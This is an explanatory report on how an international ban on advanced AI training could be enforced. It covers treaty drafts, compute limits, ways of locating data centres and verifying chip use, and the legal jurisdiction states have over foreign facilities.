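# Enforcing a global ban on dual-use technology: court orders and the seizure of data centres

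## What it would mean to enforce a ban across borders

Dual-use technology means goods, software or know-how with both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. A centrifuge, for example, can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Governments have controlled trade in dual-use technology for decades. The European Union's 2021 export regulation covers items with both civil and military uses, including software and technical knowledge, and American export rules use a similar definition. These rules mostly require exporters to apply for a licence. They seldom ban a technology outright, because a ban would also prevent its civilian uses.

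Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a dual-use technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that "the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Some researchers and politicians want to go further than licensing and ban the most powerful AI everywhere. Their main fear is that developers might be unable to control artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every mental task.

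No global ban on AI development is in force. Enforcing one would require the power to stop a computation in any country. The evidence on whether this is possible comes from partial cases such as export controls, sanctions, server seizures and court orders with effects abroad.

Supporters of a ban want it to be worldwide because developers are racing one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for others to catch up. These are rough guesses from 2025, but the argument requires only that somebody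 else would eventually carry on.

### Who has proposed a ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written at the AI company Conjecture, is an early full treaty text. Its parties would prohibit AI systems, civilian or military, whose development took more than a set amount of computation. They would also report the locations of their large concentrations of chips and rehearse emergency shutdowns. The text contains little on enforcement beyond each state's promise to take "appropriate measures", and the parties would negotiate an international agency later.

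Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed regulation instead of a ban, with a stronger means of enforcement. An international agency would certify each country's rules for the largest AI projects, and countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips.

MIRI's November 2025 draft is the more detailed plan for a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an Executive Council that decides unanimously. A technical body would track chips, inspect sites and approve or refuse large projects. MIRI's *Summary* lists responses to a violation, from extra monitoring to sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan would give up useful AI, lose the American lead and impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

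Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed two bills to restrict AI, neither of which has become law. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a second bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also make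 it American policy to pursue international agreements and to use tools such as export controls.

Diplomacy has moved more slowly. In September 2026, Guterres warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, he asked governments to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risk. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted it within a year, with independent oversight. The framework would include common testing, transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The list includes no prohibition and no power to close anything. Guterres leaves office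 at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to MIRI's plan, have some contact on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun. Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December. MIRI's path to a treaty includes secure channels between officials as an early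 stage, well before any limit on development, and the two governments are at about that stage.

### Why the data centre is the point of control

Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, the computation that sets or changes the model's numerical parameters, known as weights. A training run needs data, algorithms and a great deal of computing hardware. Both treaty drafts concentrate on the hardware because it is harder to copy or hide than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy in minutes and hide on a disk.

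Scher and colleagues write that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that a leading developer needs thousands of them. They use Nvidia's H100 chip as their standard of comparison. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. To train one large model, developers connect thousands of chips in a data centre, whose heavy power lines and cooling equipment are hard to disguise.

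Very few firms can supply such a building. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC's machines for printing the circuits come only from the Dutch company ASML. Belfield compared this with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. On that measure, AI should be easier to control than nuclear material. But AI is harder to control in one respect, because a finished model is a file that can be sent electronically, unlike uranium.

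The dual-use problem also arises inside a data centre, because the same chips that train a new model can run an existing one for paying customers, which engineers call inference. Inspectors under MIRI's draft would therefore start by working out whether a group of chips was being used for training or inference. If they could not tell, they would have to either tolerate a possible violation or switch off what might be a lawful service.

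Belfield's case depends on the stated assumption that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of concentrated computing. Better algorithms, or methods for spreading one training run over many small sites, could weaken that assumption. To guard against both, MIRI's draft would restrict the research that could produce them, which would mean policing laboratories and publications as well as data centres.

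### Four things an order can demand

"Shut it down" can mean several things, and they differ in how much they disturb and how long they last.

The narrowest measure is an order to stop a training run. The operator (the company that runs the data centre or sells its computing) ends that one job and leaves everything else working. Under MIRI's draft, the coalition's technical body could pause a run if its monitoring detected something alarming. Stopping a run is quick and easy to reverse, but the easy reversal is also a weakness, because developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training and can resume later from the last copy, possibly in another building.

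An order can instead cut off access to a finished model. Miotti's emergency article treats this separately from halting a run, and gives the example of withdrawing the programming interface through which customers' software sends requests to the model. Even a country with no large data centres has an interest in being able to do this. At the Bridgetown summit, someone asked Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign developer's models in an emergency, and she said yes, as a condition of the sale. The method works while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, but not once it has published them for download, because access then no longer depends on a single connection.

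Closing a facility stops all the work in it, including the work of customers who have done nothing wrong, and a large commercial site may have many of them. MIRI's draft would require closure wherever inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, so a site could be closed without proof that anyone had broken a rule. Closure also leaves the machines in place, and whoever controls the building can turn them on again.

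Only an order to hand over the hardware leaves the owner unable to start again, at least until they can buy more. It is also the hardest on the owner, who loses expensive property and will probably fight the order in court. MIRI's draft allows such an order as one consequence of a confirmed violation.

None of the four destroys a model that somebody has already copied. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would have its new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An official can watch an operator delete files but cannot be sure that no other copy exists.

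### Court orders and government orders

Any of these demands can come from a judge or from a government. A judge would normally use an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court and risks fines or prison. To get an injunction, someone with a legal right to sue must bring a claim and show that the operator is breaking the law or is about to. The operator usually has a chance to respond before the judge decides. Courts can issue emergency orders within hours, but these last only until a fuller hearing.

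A minister or agency issues a government order under a power granted by the legislature. Officials can act on their own initiative, sometimes on secret evidence, and the company may have to obey first and sue afterwards. This is faster, as long as the power already exists and covers the situation. If officials stretch an old statute to fit a new danger, a court may overturn the order.

Courts and executive agencies depend on each other for enforcement. Prosecutors who want to search a building or seize servers usually ask a judge for a warrant. Agencies may need a court to punish a company that ignores them, and courts rely on police or marshals to carry out their rulings. A treaty does not replace these procedures, because it binds states, and each state must still find or create a power in its own law to act against the company concerned.

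### Three kinds of jurisdiction and the *Lotus* case

Lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for people and events. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of its courts to hear a case against a particular person or company. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to use compulsion, such as arrest or seizure. The first two often extend beyond the state's borders. The United States can make rules about American chips in a Malaysian building, and an American court can hear a case against the American company that runs it. But American marshals cannot enter the building and disconnect the chips unless Malaysia agrees.

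The usual authority for that limit is the *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. On the night of 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean, and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine. France objected that Turkey had no right to try him for something he had done aboard a French ship in international waters, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court.

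In September 1927 the judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The judgment held that, without a rule permitting it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". But a state has wide freedom to legislate or hold trials at home about events elsewhere, unless some rule forbids it.

That freedom has since narrowed. States now generally justify laws that apply abroad by pointing to a link, such as the offender's nationality or harm at home, and later treaties on the law of the sea reversed the result for ship collisions. The limit on enforcement has held up much better, although France and Turkey were not arguing about it, since Turkey had made its arrest in its own port.

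States sometimes break the rule against enforcing their laws on another state's territory without its consent. When Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation to Argentina, but Israel's courts still tried him. Such an intrusion wrongs the other state, but it does not necessarily undo what the intruder achieves.

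An AI ban can lawfully get around this limit in two ways. One is consent, which a state can give in advance by treaty. Parties to MIRI's draft treaty would admit inspectors to their data centres, but countries that never signed would not have consented. The other is to put pressure on people within a state's own jurisdiction. A judge in California cannot send officers to Malaysia, but can order a company's managers in California to switch off its Malaysian machines and punish them if they refuse. The reach of a ban therefore depends heavily on who runs each site and where those people are.

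### Four example sites

Four hypothetical data centres show how much this varies. Each has the computing capacity of 50,000 H100 chips (50,000 H100-equivalents).

| Site | Location | Who runs it | Whose officers may enter without foreign consent | Main opening for outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | A US company | American | Little need for any |
| 2 | Malaysia | A US company | Malaysian | Orders to the company in the US |
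| 3 | Malaysia | A Chinese-owned company using US chips | Malaysian | US rules on the chips |
| 4 | China | The Chinese state | Chinese | Agreement or pressure between governments |

At the 2025 price, the chips in one such site would cost about $1.6 billion. MIRI's draft would require monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, and the site would have over 3,000 times that capacity. It would still have far less than the tens of millions of H100-equivalents that Belfield thought a single training run might use by 2030.

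A site of this size also leaves little time to enforce a ban. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of that speed, a site would reach the draft's ceiling for a training run, 10²⁴ operations, in roughly 14 hours. Repeating the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would take about twelve days, using Belfield's figure for the amount of computation involved. At the American site, an official who had the right order on the first morning could stop either run. At the Malaysian sites, a foreign government would first have to persuade Malaysia or find someone else to compel. At the Chinese site, the state is both the operator and the only authority entitled to enter.

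## Defining the banned activity and finding the facilities

A court order must specify exactly what the operator has to stop doing. Judges are reluctant to punish a company for disobeying an order that it could reasonably have read another way, and American federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. "Do not build superintelligence" would not meet that requirement. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test whether a system has that ability. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

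Proposals for a ban limit the amount of computation, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The total is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before starting and an inspector can check it afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar limit in 1974, when they agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which spared them from arguing about the purpose of each test. Under MIRI's draft, the parties would also treat any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended.

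### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run in advance, let officials examine the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Developers have already published the weights of many such models, so the draft would let people use them but not alter them heavily.

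Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. To stop developers from exploiting this, the draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

The main ceiling is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as it allows, and between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight sets of proposals, four of which gave a numerical ceiling. MIRI's was the lowest, and two others were a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷.

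MIRI's draft would also require any group of chips above its monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, had fast connections between them or worked together on a job, so an owner could not avoid the rule by spreading them across several rooms. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the threshold if they were in the same building. One threshold in US export rules is much higher, at 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), which equals about 758 H100s.

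The hardware rule would be easier to enforce than the ceiling on training. An inspector can count the chips in a building at any time, but a finished training run leaves mainly electronic records, which the operator controls.

### How long a banned run would take

Chips seldom reach full speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of their full 16-bit speed, 16 H100s manage about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take 158 million seconds, or about five years. Larger groups would take much less time.

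| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 293 days | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 293 days |
| 50,000 | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 58 days |

These times may be overestimates. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their full speed, which makes training two and a half times faster. At that rate, 16 chips would need two years to reach the ceiling, and an example site with 50,000 chips would need less than six hours. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports in its *Methodology* that most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers.

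Before a judge can issue even an emergency order, somebody must notice the run, collect evidence and prepare an application, which can easily take weeks. Training a model to 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, would take an example site 58 days, which might allow time for all of this and even a contested hearing. A run to 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 14 hours and would probably finish before lawyers could file the application. Inspectors might also arrive too late, since the draft suggests that they should be able to reach any declared site from an international airport within 12 hours, when such a run would be nearly over.

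For large sites, a ban has to take effect before training starts, which is why the rule on advance approval exists. An unreported run at an example site would pass 10²² FLOP after about eight minutes, and the operator would be in breach from then on, whether or not the run reached 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft's timetable for finding existing chips uses the same arithmetic. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. On Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions, clusters of those sizes would need 1.2 days, 11.7 days, 117 days and two years to reach the ceiling, so each deadline falls at or just before the point when a cluster could break the ban. But the biggest sites could finish a prohibited run on the first day, so the plan depends on governments watching them before the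 agreement comes into force.

### Finding the buildings

Sales records are the quickest way to find most of the chips. Investigators could ask chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and server companies such as Dell and Supermicro, for several years of customer records. Epoch AI estimates that five buyers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

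Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI measures ownership in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to owners in China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

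Smuggling makes the limit less certain, because the records may still list a chip under its first buyer after someone has shipped it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

A sales record usually identifies a company, but investigators still have to find its building. Planning documents can help. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the power fails, so American builders normally need an air-quality permit. The application lists the generators and may include the address and blueprints, sometimes before construction begins. But many governments don't publish such documents, and a state hiding its own project would have no reason to publish them.

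Electricity use provides another clue. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and the servers and cooling around it bring the total to roughly a kilowatt. An example site would therefore need around 50 megawatts, day and night. The local electricity company would know about a customer of that size, but not necessarily what the customer was doing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power at a steady rate, and that the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. An operator with its own power station would avoid the electricity company's meters.

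Outsiders can search for data centres in satellite images without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI looks for large cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

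Permits and company announcements depend on what owners disclose, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using satellite images as an independent check on future AI agreements.

Finally, the people who build or run a data centre can reveal it. Building one takes electricians, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers, and running one takes technicians. Whistleblowers may be the best source on a secret government project, because the government can withhold permits and electricity records but still needs staff. They are less likely to expose a small site, where fewer people know what is going on.

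The public search has progressed quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips. That figure dates from late 2025, when 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Its list of 96 sites includes two in Malaysia, one of which has 473 megawatts of computing equipment.

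The missing half is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. A government with legal powers and spy satellites could presumably find many more. But the institute acknowledges that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts, because it often learns of data centres from news reports or company announcements. A 50-megawatt site would be fairly easy to recognise in a satellite image if somebody knew where to look.

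### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a facility can become before each method of enforcement stops working, and call that size the method's "enforcement breaking point". The breaking point matters because smaller facilities can violate the ban if the ceiling on training is lower, and because developers may need less computation over time to produce equally dangerous models.

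Searching for hidden sites is the first task to become unmanageable, because a smaller building gives off fewer signs and resembles many more legitimate ones. Supervising known sites becomes more expensive as their number grows, but inspectors can still monitor each one and, if necessary, cut off its power. Tracking new chips also remains possible while only a handful of factories can make them, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

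Koopmanschap and Barten show that smaller sites are harder to recognise from the outside. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. There are also many more small sites to check. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, while between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts.

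The evidence for satellite detection above 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from one image-recognition program, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Larger sites can also be hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

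How much this matters depends on the ceiling. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to exceed the limit, so a search for larger buildings would find most of the dangerous sites. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, the same site would need three days. A site with 1,000, which satellites could not reliably distinguish from a hotel, would need a month. The lower ceiling gives a wider margin of safety against dangerous models, but it requires authorities to find sites that they cannot identify from above. Scher and colleagues accept that the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips, even with sales records and inspections.

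*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a hunt for secret data centres. One reason is that developers are learning to spread a single training run across several sites, each of which could look too small to matter. Tracking works best for chips that have not yet left the factory. Investigators would have to work out where the millions of chips already sold have gone.

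### Proving what the chips are doing

A satellite image can show that a building is a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. It also may not show who is using them, because AI companies often rent their computing power and, according to Epoch AI, the arrangements for a particular site are often secret.

To find that an operator had broken the 10²⁴ limit, a court would want proof that the job changed a model's weights, that its total computation exceeded the limit and that the defendant was responsible. The best evidence would be the job logs, training code and saved copies of the weights inside the data centre, along with testimony from engineers who worked on the run.

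Estimates made from outside a facility are least useful near the limit. If all 50,000 chips at an example site trained a model for 12 hours, they would perform about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 per cent of full speed, which is below the limit, or 1.07 × 10²⁴ at 50 per cent, which is above it. An electricity bill would not show which figure was right. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to exclude the lower figure beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in most civil cases a claimant would only have to show that the higher one was more likely.

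Outside evidence could still be enough for a search warrant, which requires less proof than a conviction, and the search might then recover the logs. Secret intelligence is harder to use in court because the government may not want to reveal its sources or methods. It would be simpler to prove that an operator failed to declare a cluster or turned inspectors away.

A treaty would need routine checks as well as evidence for trials. Scher and Thiergart found that inspectors could start work at once if governments let them in, but most technical methods needed years of research.

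| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips are present and whether anyone has moved them | Usable now, with access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know about the work | Usable now |
| Slower connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one model together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
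| Power and network measurements | Signs of training or inference | Unreliable if the operator disguises the work |
| Repeating declared jobs | Whether the operator's log is accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure devices attached to chips | A trustworthy record of each chip's activity | Needs further development |

Slower connections between groups of chips are among the more promising options. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that generate text for customers need to exchange far less data outside their group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of fast links within a group of 128 chips and very slow ones beyond it. This would prevent a huge training run, but not every run that MIRI's later draft would ban. At 40 per cent of full speed, a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 229 days.

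Inspectors could also audit a site's computing time. The operator would declare every job, inspectors would repeat a sample to check the declarations, and the operator would then have to show that too little time was left over for a banned run. An example site has 36 million chip-hours (hours of work by one chip) available in 30 days, and a run to 10²⁴ takes about 700,000, so inspectors would have to account for more than 98 per cent of the month's chip-hours to rule out a violation. They would also have to confirm that idle chips were really idle. There would be many of these, as Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance typically hold data centres' average power use to 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

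Secure devices could take over much of this work. One design puts a separate processor beside each AI chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. If someone tampers with the casing, the device destroys the chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and expected the most secure versions to take another two to five years. They would keep inspectors on site until the devices are ready.

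Investigators can estimate a data centre's computing capacity without going inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia, China, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment, based on satellite images, company disclosures and the efficiency of Huawei's chips. The chips use about twice as much power as H100s for the same capacity, which makes the site easier to spot. The site is somewhat larger than the fourth example site, and a company owns its chips, but a foreign government would face a similar problem. To learn whether the chips were training a banned model, it would need the operator's records, an informant or China's permission to inspect.

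## Working out who can be ordered to stop

A court or ministry must address its order to someone who can carry it out, and must have a recognised link to that person or to the data centre. Several states may have a link to the same site. For example, a Chinese company might run American chips in a Malaysian building for customers in Europe. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls such a link a "jurisdictional hook", meaning a legal basis for claiming authority over something that would otherwise be outside a government's reach. The main hooks are the site's location, the nationality of its operator or owner, the effects its work has in other countries, and the origin of its chips.

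### The links between a state and a data centre

Location gives a state the most power. Every government accepts that a country can make laws for the buildings on its territory and use its police to enforce them. Malaysia could close the second or third example site, whoever owned it, if Malaysian law gave a judge or official that power. A state that has only the other links to a site can apply pressure only from within its own territory, as the *Lotus* rule requires.

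A state can also regulate its nationals abroad, including companies, and other governments widely accept this in principle. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China require their companies to hand over data on request, including data they store abroad. A similar law could require a company to end a training run at a foreign site.

Ownership gives a country a weaker claim to authority over a company than registration does. International law usually treats a company as a national of the country that registered it, wherever its shareholders live. The International Court of Justice relied on this rule in 1970, when it rejected a claim by Belgium on behalf of Belgian shareholders in Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company. The issue arose more directly in 1982, after the United States had forbidden the foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply oil and gas equipment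 to the Soviet Union. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American owner, therefore withheld instruments that a French customer had ordered for a Soviet project. A court in The Hague held that American ownership did not make Sensor an American company, and ordered it to deliver.

States also claim authority over conduct abroad because of its effects at home, but this is more controversial. In 1945 an American appeals court applied US competition law to foreign aluminium producers who had agreed abroad to limit their output, because they had intended to affect American imports and had succeeded. Other governments objected to this reasoning for decades. The European Union's highest court accepted a version of it in 2017, in a case about a fine on the chipmaker Intel, but required effects that were foreseeable, immediate and substantial. A training run might not meet that test, since any harm would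 come later, when someone used the model. Governments also claim authority over a few foreign acts that threaten their security, such as forging their currency, and might try to add dangerous AI to the list. But if superintelligence endangered everyone, every state could claim authority over every large training run, and they would still have to decide which of them should act.

Other governments are least willing to accept jurisdiction based on the origin of the chips. American export rules continue to apply to American chips after their first sale, and the foreign direct product rule extends them to many chips made abroad with American technology. The United States can use these rules to forbid a buyer to resell or move the chips, and can punish those who disobey, but the rules do not entitle it to switch the chips off. In the 1982 dispute, the European Community protested that goods and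 technology have no nationality. Companies often comply anyway because they depend on their American suppliers.

This link covers many sites. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Washington think tank CNAS's index of 185 government-backed projects, lists Nvidia as a supplier to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

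### How much foreign computing American companies run

The nationality link is useful only to a government whose companies run many of the world's data centres. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure this for sites outside the United States. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about computing projects in each of 193 countries. They checked the results by hand, and searched Google and industry databases where Perplexity gave no clear answer. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion in existing and planned investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

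| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Local company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but theirs were much more expensive than the rest. In 26 countries, all the investment that Richardson and colleagues could trace to American or Chinese operators was American, and in eight it was all Chinese. Chinese companies worked mainly in Africa and South Asia.

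To estimate America's worldwide reach, Richardson and colleagues added the sites in the United States. They used a 2025 figure from the market research company Synergy Research Group, which put the country's share of the world's computing capacity at 54 per cent. If American companies also run 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, the US government has a possible claim over about 76 per cent of world capacity. Using the 56 per cent figure for AI projects raises this to about 80 per cent.

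These are rough estimates. They treat investment as a measure of computing capacity, although building costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts on chips. The dataset stops in September 2024 and includes planned sites, some of which may never open. Governments have started many projects since then, and CNAS counted more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Foreign companies may also be losing share, since projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent of the CNAS index between April and August 2026.

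The American share could be as high as 93 per cent, rather than 76 per cent, if every unidentified operator is American. The 76 per cent could also be too high because of missing Chinese data. Chinese companies account for only 5 per cent, even including sites inside China, which is implausibly low for the country with the second-largest AI industry. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that some governments deliberately under-report their computing projects.

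The estimate for AI has a more serious problem. Synergy's 54 per cent comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies, and much of their capacity is not used for AI. According to CNAS, the United States and China host 90 per cent of the computing power for the most advanced AI. That leaves 10 per cent for all other countries, so American operators there could add at most 10 percentage points to what the United States already reaches by location, whereas Richardson and colleagues' method adds 26. For the largest training runs, the nationality link probably matters less than their headline figure suggests, although it would still be very useful in a country such as Malaysia.

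### Why a claim may not give control

An American judge can have a good claim to jurisdiction over a foreign data centre and still be unable to stop it. Richardson and colleagues write that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

One obstacle is that multinational companies usually work through local subsidiaries. Microsoft, for example, serves Europe "through corporate entities headquartered in Europe", according to The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans amid fears of weaponisation*. A US judge could order the parent to use its power as a shareholder, which normally includes replacing the subsidiary's directors. But the directors must obey the law of the country where they work, and a local court can remove the subsidiary from the parent's control.

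In 1965 a French court temporarily took control of a subsidiary away from its American parent. The US Treasury had ordered the parent, a maker of lorry trailers called Fruehauf, to have the subsidiary cancel a sale to the French company Berliet, which was going to export the trailers to China. Fruehauf owned about two-thirds of the subsidiary and had a majority on its board. The French directors went to court, and the judges put an administrator in charge for three months so that the subsidiary could fulfil the contract. They reasoned that cancelling it could ruin the subsidiary and put more than 600 people out of work. The Treasury did not punish Fruehauf, which no longer controlled the subsidiary. A Malaysian court could likewise put an administrator in charge of a data centre if an American shutdown order threatened local jobs or customers.

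Microsoft has made promises that would encourage such resistance. In 2025 its president, Brad Smith, said the company would go to court against any government order to suspend its European cloud services. Fortune reports that if Microsoft were losing in court, it would give European partners access to computer code stored in Switzerland. IT Pro's *Microsoft says it’ll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands* adds that a board made up entirely of European nationals would oversee its European data centres. These directors could refuse an American order with little fear of arrest while they stayed in Europe.

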